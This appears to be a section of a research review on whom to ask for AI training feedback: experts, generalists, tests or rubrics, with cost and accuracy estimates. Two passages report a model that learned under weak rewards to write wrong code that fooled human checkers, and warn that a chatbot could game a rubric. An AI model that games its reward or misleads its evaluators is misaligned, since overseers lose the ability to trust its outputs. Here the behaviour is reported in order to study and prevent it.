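Corrections are more valuable for safety than for speed. Human review removed most of the serious errors from the machine-written clinical notes described earlier. However, a physician who has already read the draft can't give an independent opinion.

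Software can also help experts who disagree about where to set cut-offs. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis*, Coyner, Young and colleagues gave eleven specialists in retinopathy of prematurity a machine-generated score for how abnormal the vessels were, to test whether this made their diagnoses more consistent. According to the title, diagnosis improved. A shared score gives everyone the same reference point, although any error in it will affect everyone who relies on it.

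### Who should be asked for what

For the patient on lisinopril, a developer first needs to know whether each draft is safe to send. A comparison can't show this, because an annotator comparing two dangerous drafts still picks one as better. Someone with clinical training has to judge safety, except that a generalist with a search engine can do it where a reliable source has a clear answer, as it does for ibuprofen and lisinopril. A developer could ask a physician to pass or fail each draft and collect finer comparisons only for the drafts that pass.

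Among drafts that pass, patients are the best judges of whether they can follow the advice. The laypeople in Afolabi and colleagues' study were not wrong to find Gemini's answers easier to read, and a physician may be a poor judge of what confuses a patient. A developer can ask patients which reply is clearer or which tells them what to do next, but shouldn't ask which is better, because that invites them to judge the medicine as well.

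If no draft passes, the developer should ask a physician to correct the best one. But if the drafts are as bad as the ECG readings in MOOVE, correcting one may take longer than starting again, and a specialist in the relevant field should write the answer. A psychiatrist would probably be little better than a generalist at reading an ECG.

The developer also has to settle some questions that annotators can't, such as whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. If the guidelines don't cover these questions, the training data will depend on which psychiatrist labeled each reply.

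## What does the evidence from programming and law show?

Anyone can run a program to find out whether it works, which isn't possible with a reply to a suicidal patient. A programmer writes a test that gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer. For a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates, a test might input [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] and check that the function returns [2, 3]. A novice can see whether the test passed, so on that point her label is as good as an engineer's.

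Once good tests exist, people only have to judge what the tests leave out, such as whether the code is readable, whether its design suits the rest of the project, and whether it solves the user's actual problem.

### What passing the tests leaves open

To measure how much automatic tests miss, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

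To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know who had written each patch, accepted only 68% of these but rated them on average about 90% of the way to acceptable. They seem to have differed mainly over the cut-off, like the eye specialists who ranked images similarly but set different thresholds for disease. A developer would therefore learn more from their ratings than from their yes-or-no decisions.

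The models had one attempt at each problem and no feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may avoid them anyway.

Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 of them broken, or 34% of the benchmark, while AI agents working with a researcher counted 200. Some tests rejected correct programs for missing details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete programs. Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same review, so the true share could be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in CodeForce-CoTs,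 where the tests for half the problems missed known errors and 84% of the dataset's test suites had flaws.

A bad test does more damage than a bad annotator, because it mislabels every attempt at a task in the same way.

### How often programmers miss errors

Programmers are not very good at judging tests. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, to judge ten assertions each, all written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

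The gap was biggest for the function that finds shared elements. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one caught the error, which appears when the first list contains the same shared element twice.

If the programmers' impressions follow a bell curve, these rates suggest they would pick the correct one of two assertions roughly 67% of the time. That is close to the 65% used earlier for an unreliable annotator, even though the programmers knew the language.

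Plain-language explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, did best when they could match the assertion to the function's description one requirement at a time. Matching them this way reveals missing requirements but not necessarily logical errors in the ones that are present.

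Letting people run the code doesn't solve the problem either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The students could write and run their own tests, but in a pilot study they wrote only 2.4 on average, all simple. To imitate this checking, the researchers trained the model that wrote the programs by rewarding it whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for the programming problem.

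Training barely increased how often the model's programs were correct, but the students approved more of them. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote. Wen and colleagues then instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem and were written by people without a time limit. With this reward, the model's programs improved and misled the students far less often.

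The experiment shows how an experienced programmer's haste can turn into a bias that the model learns to exploit. Both models were small, and the researchers chose the weak reward to match the students' habits, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

### Do experienced programmers judge better?

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate. But their participants included no real novices, and ten judgements per person could easily miss a modest difference. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which users with moderate programming experience failed to spot the mistakes in 39% of ChatGPT's answers. That figure can't be compared directly with the other two, because the material differed.

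According to *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), researchers have mostly studied professionals and students separately rather than comparing them with each other and with non-programmers. NVIDIA's software engineers agreed closely when they compared programming answers, but only after the filtering described earlier, and no generalists judged the same pairs. It therefore remains unclear how much worse novices would be at judging code. Someone who can't read code would have to rely on tests or on how tidy the code looks.

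Knowing a specific tool may matter more than years of practice. OpenAI's contractors in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) had a median of five years' Python experience, yet they sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know the library a program used.

### How much machine-written critiques help

That study was mainly meant to test whether a model could find what the contractors missed. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into working programs and recorded each one, so the correct answers were known. Other contractors then reviewed the code, taking a median of about 50 minutes for each critique.

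CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and they invented fewer bugs than the model did alone.

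McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second annotator marked down answers rated flawless only 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the critic selected which answers people reviewed again, and some reviewers may have believed false criticisms.

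The contractors also compared critiques, and they agreed with each other more when they had a description of the known bug. Giving annotators the relevant fact should also increase agreement in other comparisons that depend on something they may not know.

Models have become much better at reviewing code since 2024, but people still have limited time to read what the models write. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers who saw AI-written patches spent 5.5% longer on each review, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The extra time disappeared when the patches were collapsed so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

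*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier finding that programmers also leave about 60% to 70% of AI reviewers' comments unresolved. Some of the unresolved comments may have been right.

Another approach is to have the model mark risky code and leave the verdict to a person. A tool that does this, presented in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), located defects 3.3 times as well as a basic AI reviewer, though its precision and recall were still modest. It is less clear whether such help makes people better judges. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that check whether the help directs people to important problems or makes their reviews shallower.

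### What the productivity trials say about repairing code

Programmers who use AI tools often have to fix the code the tools write, so trials of these tools give some idea of when a correction is quicker than a demonstration, but their results differ sharply.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelancers wrote a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. The 35 who finished in each group took 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, or 56% less time with the tool. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked through 246 real issues in projects they knew well. Researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each issue, and the programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. METR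 (2026) later ran a trial with newer tools and more programmers.

| Trial | Programmers | Work | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 70 freelancers who finished | One small web server | 56% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 regular contributors | Issues in their own projects | 19% more |
| METR's follow-up | 10 from the earlier trial | Issues in their own projects | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
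| METR's follow-up | 47 new recruits | Issues in their own projects | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The web server task is "short" only in that it is small and self-contained. Without AI, it took the freelancers longer than the two hours that issues averaged in Becker and colleagues' trial. The tasks differed in how much surrounding code a programmer or model had to understand. The open-source projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines, and the programmers reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years.

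Familiarity also makes writing faster, so a draft saves less time. Suppose checking a draft takes 15 minutes, and 44% of drafts are usable as they stand while the rest are useless. If a newcomer would need 90 minutes to write the code, using drafts saves about 25 minutes on average. If an expert would need only 30, using drafts takes about two minutes longer. Becker and colleagues found that programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and that the slowdown was larger on issues they knew better.

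The two groups also had to meet different standards. The freelancers were finished when their server passed 12 tests they could see, and they earned more for finishing sooner. Nobody measured the quality of their code. The open-source programmers had to satisfy their project's reviewers, and METR's maintainers showed that such reviewers reject a lot of code that passes tests. Reviews like that would probably have used up some of the time the freelancers saved.

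Peng and colleagues' estimates also suggest, with some uncertainty, that less experienced programmers benefited more from AI assistance. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved more debugging tasks with a language model, while experienced programmers did slightly better without one. Novices may therefore be better at correcting than demonstrating, provided tests can catch the errors they would miss.

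Lijo reanalysed Becker and colleagues' data in 2026 and found that the size of the slowdown depends on what is measured. The typical issue took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%, or by 34% without adjusting for the AI issues happening to be harder. Under a more cautious method, used because there were so few programmers, the range around the 19% just includes zero. Because nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, the data are consistent with AI having helped on only 3% of issues, but also with it having helped on 82%. The average doesn't show this share, which a developer would want to know when deciding which drafts to send out for correction.

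The follow-up points towards a speed-up, but METR considers its numbers unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removes the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR thinks the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than it measured. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how long corrections take today.

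One finding from the first trial is likely to hold up longer. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A developer who wants to know whether corrections take experts less time than demonstrations should therefore time the experts instead of asking them.

All of these trials measured productivity, and a programmer can save time by letting errors through. None tested whether the corrected code would be good training data. In Lijo's reanalysis, programmers spent 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

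### Law has fewer automatic checks

Running a program can show whether it works, but a contract can't be tested this way. A court may eventually decide what a clause means, but only if the parties dispute it, so legal datasets usually treat lawyers' judgments as the correct answers.

Collecting labels from lawyers is slow. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, describe how dozens of law students, lawyers and machine-learning researchers spent a year building CUAD, a set of contracts labeled for 41 kinds of important clause. Two dozen people working only five hours a week would have spent about 6,000 hours on it, which would cost some $430,000 at the median American lawyer's wage of $72 an hour. Students cost less, and the true hours could be quite different, but such labels are clearly expensive.

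Tseng and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the experts. The best 2024 model was right 82% of the time about whether a contract excerpt contained a given kind of clause. On a second dataset, where legal professionals had sorted paragraphs of court decisions into seven types by function, the best model was right 47% of the time. Newer models are much stronger. The researchers describe the models they tested as far behind human experts, but they counted the original labels as 100% correct and never had other lawyers redo them, so the gap includes any mistakes and disagreements among the lawyers.

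The study didn't give lawyers, law students and laypeople the same documents, and nobody in it wrote, compared or corrected an answer. The lawyers in GDPval did write and compare work, but the figures given earlier are averages across 44 occupations. The following argument about laypeople is therefore based on the nature of legal errors, not on measurements.

When a chatbot's answer cites a court case, a false citation looks the same to a lay reader as a true one, with a plausible name, a year and a page number. She can search a database to find out whether the case exists. It is much harder for her to tell whether the judgment supports the claim, and she may not think to check whether a higher court has since overturned it.

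A missed exception is worse, because nothing in the answer points to it. Suppose page 12 of a contract limits what a supplier must pay for its mistakes to one year's fees, and page 31 removes that limit if the supplier leaks customer data. A client asks how much she could recover after a leak. The chatbot answers "one year's fees" and quotes page 12 word for word. A careful layperson confirms that the quotation is accurate and approves the answer, but a lawyer knows that such limits usually have exceptions and keeps reading.

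A comparison would help the layperson if a second draft mentioned page 31, since she could check that page herself. If both drafts missed it, she would choose the better-written wrong answer, and she would probably fail to correct either one.

### Paying experts to write the checks

The two fields differ mainly in how much an expert can settle in advance.

| What needs checking | Programming | Law |
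|---|---|---|
| Stated requirements | Tests | A generalist with a lawyer's checklist |
| Whether references exist | Running the code | A database search |
| Something nobody thought to require | An engineer | A lawyer |
| Whether it is good work | Someone who knows the project | A lawyer who knows the client |

Where a test can check the work, it soon becomes cheaper than a person's judgement. If an engineer paid $64 an hour spends two hours writing tests for one problem, they cost $128. Judging a single program takes her ten minutes and costs about $11, so the tests pay for themselves after 12 programs, and training can involve thousands of attempts. A lawyer can save money in a similar way by writing a rubric. If she spends an hour, at $72, listing what a good answer about the leaked data must contain, such as the exception on page 31, a generalist can check each answer in three minutes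 for 80 cents. Judging each answer herself would take ten minutes and cost $12, so the rubric saves money from the seventh answer.

These sums assume that the tests and checklists are good. Reading them over doesn't seem to be enough to confirm that, since programmers who read incorrect assertions missed about half of them. A more reliable method is to try the check on work with a known fault, as OpenAI did when contractors inserted bugs into code. An engineer can break a correct program in several ways and see whether the tests fail. A lawyer can delete the exception from a sound answer and see whether a generalist with the checklist still passes it.

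## How should a training system decide whom to ask, and for what?

An expert can't write a checklist for every question in advance, so someone has to decide who labels each new item and in what form. Developers mostly use rules of thumb. Researchers have also designed systems that make these choices during training, using estimates of how reliable each person is and sometimes how much they charge.

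### Expertise that depends on the question

How reliable a label is depends on who gave it and how well that person knows the particular question, but the training system has only the labels. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this the expertise problem.

The experiments used four simulated teachers (the field's word for anyone who gives feedback). Each teacher compared clips of simulated robots and was reliable for one region of possible behaviour, with a β that decreased outside it. The robots had to learn either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. In the basic version, the system tended to select pairs of clips for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain, and a randomly chosen teacher compared each pair. The other versions sent each pair to the teacher with the highest β for it. The table gives final scores, averaged over five runs.

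| Who answers | Which pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Uncertain | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert teacher | Uncertain | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert teacher | Similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert teacher | Both similar and uncertain | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the right teacher clearly helped with walking. The gain on the pole task is less certain, because scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of over 330 points) that chance could explain much of it.

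The last two rows address pairs whose clips fall in different teachers' regions, so no teacher judges the pair well. This is like asking a cardiologist or a dermatologist to choose between a reply that handles a patient's heart drug well and one that handles her rash well. Pairing similar clips avoids this problem, but very similar clips may teach the system little, which could be why this method hurt performance on the pole task. With real specialists, a developer could often avoid the problem by splitting each reply and having each specialist compare one part.

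The researchers gave the algorithm every teacher's true β for every pair. They acknowledge that this is impossible with real people, and their early attempts to estimate expertise suggested that it is hard. The gains in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

A developer can also judge experts by the effect of their labels on the model. The method in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) scores how well each expert suits each question, and weights its choice of experts by how much new labels improve the model on a validation set, relative to their cost. This avoids estimating β, but someone trustworthy must label the validation set. If laypeople label it, the method could favour whoever shares their mistakes.

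### Why a less reliable teacher can be more informative

A less reliable teacher is sometimes the better one to ask, according to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023). A teacher who never errs always picks the better draft, however small the difference, so her choices show only how the drafts rank. If a teacher errs more often when two drafts are close in quality, her error rate also shows how far apart they are.

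Suppose two replies about back pain differ only in that one adds a line about stretching. A hundred picks come from teachers whose β is known to be 1, and 62 of them favour the longer reply. Turning the formula for β around gives

gap = ln(62 / 38) / β = 0.49

If 88 of the hundred picks had favoured it, the gap would be 1.99. Perfect teachers would have split 100 to 0 in both cases. The 0.49 estimate is rough, because its 95% range with a hundred picks is about 0.1 to 0.9.

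When a system has to trade one quality against another, it needs to know how much each one matters. If advice on stretching improves a reply but extra length makes it worse, those two facts alone don't settle whether to add a line about stretching. However, the developer could show a perfectly reliable teacher the reply with and without the line, and her one choice would settle the question. Barnett and colleagues' result is about the value of the next single answer when the pairs are chosen at random, so it applies somewhat less if the developer can choose the pairs.

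They tested the idea with 21 simulated teachers, whose reliability (β) ranged from 0 to 4, comparing restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. For each question, their method picked the teacher whose answer was expected to reduce the system's error most. Over 100 questions, it learned the true preferences more accurately than methods that always asked the most reliable teacher, asked a random one, or always asked one with a β of 1. It asked reliable teachers first, to learn which features were good and which were bad. As its estimates narrowed, it moved to less reliable teachers to find out how much each feature mattered.

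This seems to contradict the earlier argument that comparisons need more expertise as a chatbot improves and its drafts become more alike, but the simulated teachers erred only at random. Late in a chatbot's training, two drafts may differ mainly in a fact that generalists don't know, and their errors on such a pair don't indicate the size of the gap between the drafts.

The method also fails if the developer does not know β, since the same split would fit a β of 0.5 and a gap of 0.98. Bias shared by the annotators is a worse problem. If 62 of 100 laypeople prefer draft A because it is friendly, the formula returns a gap of 0.49 in favour of the dangerous reply. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the β values were known and did not account for systematic bias.

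### Weighing reliability against price

Barnett and colleagues ignored what each teacher costs. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add prices, and they also let the system decide whether to ask anyone at all. In their setting, the system chooses between actions that produce different kinds of item, and it can't see how valuable the items are. It works like this:

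1. The system keeps a list of possible worlds, each with its own values for the items and its own odds that each action produces each item. It assigns every world a probability.
2. At each step it can act, which earns a reward it cannot see, or pay a particular teacher to compare two randomly drawn items.
3. For each option, it simulates many possible futures and estimates the total reward after fees, counting later rewards for slightly less.
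4. It takes the option with the highest estimate and updates the probabilities. An answer from a teacher with a high β usually shifts them a lot, and an answer from a teacher with a β near zero hardly shifts them.

The system pays for an answer only when the answer could improve what it does next by enough to cover the fee. When fees were higher, it asked less often and took longer to find the best action.

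In one test, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which kinds of paper suited her. Over 20 versions of the problem, it earned more reward and learned the student's interests more accurately than systems that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. When a random professor answered each question, the system usually failed to find the best conference.

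The comparison overstates the method's advantage because the fixed-schedule systems learned from the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the more relevant of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time even when their relevance differs by 8 points. Most developers would have found out that the third professor was better and asked him instead. So the test is better evidence for the value of learning who is reliable than for the value of the method's elaborate planning.

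The other test was a simulated trial of two COVID-19 vaccines, in which the "teachers" were ways of checking whether a patient was infected. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62. The researchers took each one's reliability from published studies. The trial had to keep infections down and identify the better vaccine.

| Strategy | Reward during the trial | Found the best vaccine |
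|---|---|---|
| Active Teacher Selection | High | Yes |
| Choose vaccines at random, never test | Slightly higher | No |
| Test on a fixed schedule, then stop | Lower, because of testing costs | Yes |

Never testing did slightly better than Active Teacher Selection on the measure the system was maximising. Active Teacher Selection did better overall only because the trial had a second goal. A developer training a chatbot is usually in the same position, since she cares more about the finished model than the replies it gives while she collects labels, but she has to build that preference into the reward.

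Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If every teacher compares the same pair and the developer knows which item is better, the log odds of a correct pick put all the teachers on one scale, even if nobody knows how much better that item is. In simulations with one teacher's β at 0.01 and another's at 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which would be small enough to distinguish a guesser from a competent annotator but too large to distinguish two physicians of similar skill.

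The method gives each teacher one β for all questions, so it cannot represent a cardiologist who is weak on rashes. It also assumes that all teachers want the same thing. Two of the three psychiatrists described earlier had different priorities when judging replies, and a system like this would probably treat the one in the minority as unreliable and stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues similarly worry that estimates of β may correlate with seniority or cultural background and lead the system to ignore some groups. They tested only small problems in which the system could list every possible world, so a reward model for a chatbot would need approximations that nobody has yet tried in this framework.

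### A separate β for each form of feedback

The same person may compare well and demonstrate badly, so a system that chooses between forms of feedback needs a separate β for each. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two drafts whose rewards differ by 1. With an assumed β of 1, the system gives such a mistake a 27% probability and barely changes its estimate of the reward. With an assumed β of 5, the probability is less than 1%, and one mistake nearly rules out the true reward. A developer who is unsure about an annotator should therefore choose a low β.

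A wrong β also makes the system ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person whose β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for pressing a stop button. A system that assumed β was 1 for all three learned much less than one with the right values, mainly because it chose the wrong questions. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the popular rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, because the best kind of feedback depends on the person.

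Even with a perfect teacher, the best form of feedback depends on how much of it the system can collect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many possible rewards each form rules out in small grid worlds. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one implies that the demonstrated path is better than every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones, while demonstrations show only the best.

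Comparisons worked poorly when the pairs were random. In a world with lava to avoid, two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava, and the system learned more from stop signals. Similarly, a developer learns nothing about drug safety from comparing two drafts that both mention the ibuprofen risk. She has to choose pairs that differ on the point she cares about.

Metz and colleagues compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The forms were demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, ratings, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Other forms often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Scores for groups of situations did best overall and coped well with noise, but they would be hard to collect from people. Demonstrations did best on a swimming task.

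Averaging the reward models from all six forms of feedback gave mixed results. The average matched the best single form on one running robot but did no better than a typical form on a walking robot. The researchers simulated all the feedback, took the demonstrations from highly trained systems, and used about the same number of items for each form. A developer would pay far more for 10,000 demonstrations than for 10,000 comparisons, so the study doesn't rank the forms by value for money.

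Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit one reward model to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals together, with a separate noise model for each form of feedback. Using all four was best or nearly best in four of six environments. Fitting them jointly also clearly beat averaging separately trained reward models. On a spacecraft-landing task, where a score of 100 is about as good as training on the true reward, the joint method scored 93.5 and averaging scored 59.9. Demonstrations alone scored 115.7 on that task, though, so adding other forms doesn't always help.

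The researchers then made some of the feedback noisier than the system assumed. The combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were noisier, because the other forms made up for the errors. It kept only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were noisier. The experiments used small grid worlds and simulated people, but the result fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β. Developers should test people more carefully before relying on their demonstrations than before relying on their comparisons.

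None of these models accounts for effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who taught a robot by answering comparison questions rated the physical demand at 3.8, while another 12 who guided its arm by hand rated it at 31.7. A demonstrator's β probably falls as they tire, so a value fitted at the start of a session may soon be too high.

### Comparing first and editing only when necessary

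Chatbot developers have rarely published algorithms like these, but they do describe how they handle the same problem in practice. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes the process at a Chinese AI company, where a model sorts each question by type, such as programming, history or writing, and software sends the answers to annotators who specialise in that type. The annotators rank the answers, score each one for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and highlight any errors with a note. They edit the best answer only if it falls short.

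Ranking the answers first and editing the best one only if it falls short saves money because annotators skip most of the editing. If ranking takes three minutes, editing takes ten, and the best answer falls short 30% of the time, a question takes six minutes on average instead of 13. The company saved more by removing questions on which its models' answers were all good or all about equally good, since ranking those answers teaches the models little.

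The report does not measure whether this arrangement beat any other, so it shows only that a developer found it workable. The arrangement is weakest where an annotator decides whether the best answer is good enough. That decision requires judging safety and correctness, and an annotator who can't see the fault in an answer will approve it and never edit it. In medicine or law, an expert should make at least this decision, even if generalists do the ranking. The expert can also leave a note for someone else to act on, as NVIDIA's reviewers did for its editors.

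The company didn't always ask annotators for demonstrations either. According to the report, expecting annotators to always write good answers is unrealistic and uneconomical for tasks that need expertise or creativity. Instead, the developers collected well-written existing texts and had a model write a question that each text would answer. This gives a developer expert writing without hiring experts. It suits essays and advertising copy better than medical advice, where patients gave poor ratings to the official explanations described earlier.

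### A few demonstrations, then many comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how to split a fixed number of training examples between written answers and comparisons. They trained small open models in over 1,000 runs, with 100 to 20,000 examples, on summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and grade-school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixture usually had more comparisons than demonstrations, often three times as many. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. If a demonstration costs four times as much as a comparison, the smaller set costs about a seventh as much as the larger one.

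Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. When demonstrations made up even a tenth of the data, results on analytical benchmarks improved by 15% to 20%. The researchers read 50 of the answers to find out why. The untrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, while the training data required worked steps in a set format. Comparisons alone got the model to show some working, but it needed a few demonstrations to learn the format.

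This evidence supports buying few demonstrations, but not necessarily from experts. Raghavendra and colleagues did not vary who wrote the answers, and for mathematics a language model wrote them. If the demonstrations mainly teach a format, a trained generalist who knows the guidelines could write them, and the expert's time would be better spent on other work. A developer whose chatbot already answers in the right style may need demonstrations only where its answers are wrong, and those need an expert.

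The finding is also consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' results. Their system only had to infer what a person wanted, whereas these models also had to learn how to produce the right kind of answer. A developer who faces both problems has a reason to start with some demonstrations, even from people who are better at comparing answers than writing them.

### Experts writing rubrics for others to apply

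An expert can also spend her time writing a rubric for generalists or a model to apply, like the lawyer's checklist in the previous section. The closest thing to a direct test of this approach is the study in which pupils graded biology work using criteria they had helped to write, and their grades closely matched their teacher's. Skywork's annotators also filtered training data better when they saw what a good answer needed.

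Models can apply some standards without people. According to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, a language model's scores were good enough to use directly for some mathematics and reasoning questions that came with a correct answer. Those are the easiest cases, because the model only had to match a reply's answer to the correct one. Judging whether a reply "warns clearly about kidney damage" is harder, so an expert should check a sample of the model's judgments before a developer relies on them.

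A rubric written by one person reflects that person's biases rather than those of many people. If the three psychiatrists had each written a rubric for replies about suicidal thoughts, a chatbot trained on the strictest one's rubric would probably recite that it is an AI, while a chatbot trained on another's might rarely say so. The developer should therefore have a second expert review the rubric, and should settle questions of policy herself. Training also pushes a chatbot towards whatever the rubric rewards. In the experiment with weak programming tests, the model learned to write wrong programs that passed them, and a chatbot could likewise learn to mention every item in a rubric without giving sensible advice. Adding criteria whenever an expert rejects a reply that passes the rubric would limit this.

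### A priced example

Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and picks the better of two drafts 90% of the time, while a generalist charges $20 an hour and picks it 65% of the time. If a comparison takes either of them three minutes, it costs $7.50 from the expert and $1 from the generalist.

The table uses the majority-vote calculation from earlier. The shared-bias column uses the earlier mix of pairs, in which generalists are right on 90% of the easy two thirds but only 15% of the misleading third.

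| Who compares | Cost per pair | Right, independent errors | Right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generalist | $1.00 | 65% | 65% |
| 7 generalists | $7.00 | 80% | 67% |
| 17 generalists | $17.00 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 expert | $7.50 | 90% | 90% |

Even if their errors are independent, it takes 17 generalists voting on a pair to match the expert, which costs more than twice as much. But a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so the developer may not need every label to be right and could have each generalist label a different pair instead. A pick that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information, about eight times the 0.066 bits in a pick that is right 65% of the time. The expert costs 7.5 times as much as a generalist, so both provide nearly the same information for the money, and the developer may as well hire whoever is easier to find.

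When generalists share a bias, adding more of them can't raise accuracy above 67%. Spreading them over more pairs doesn't help either, because the reward model then learns the bias. The developer has to bring in the expert somewhere, but asking her only when generalists disagree works poorly. Three generalists disagree on 27% of the easy pairs and on only 38% of the misleading ones, because they usually agree on the wrong answer when a pair is misleading.

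| Arrangement under shared bias | Cost per pair | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judges every pair | $7.50 | 90% |
| Three generalists vote, expert decides if they disagree | $5.31 | 76% |
| Expert judges pairs that need specialist knowledge, three generalists vote on the rest | $4.50 | 95% |
| Three generalists vote on every pair, using the expert's checklist | $4.15 | 96% |

Sorting pairs by topic before anyone labels them works much better, if the sorting is accurate. If it sends a quarter of the misleading pairs to the generalists, accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. To be cautious, a developer could send the expert any pair that mentions a drug.

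The checklist row assumes that the expert spends an hour writing a checklist that covers 1,000 comparisons, and that using it slows each generalist to four minutes per comparison but makes them right on 85% of the misleading pairs. If they are right on only 50% of those pairs, the vote is right 81% of the time. If the checklist covers fewer than about 43 comparisons, paying the expert to judge them herself is cheaper. A developer can measure the generalists' accuracy on misleading pairs cheaply by having the expert label a hundred pairs that they have already judged with the checklist.

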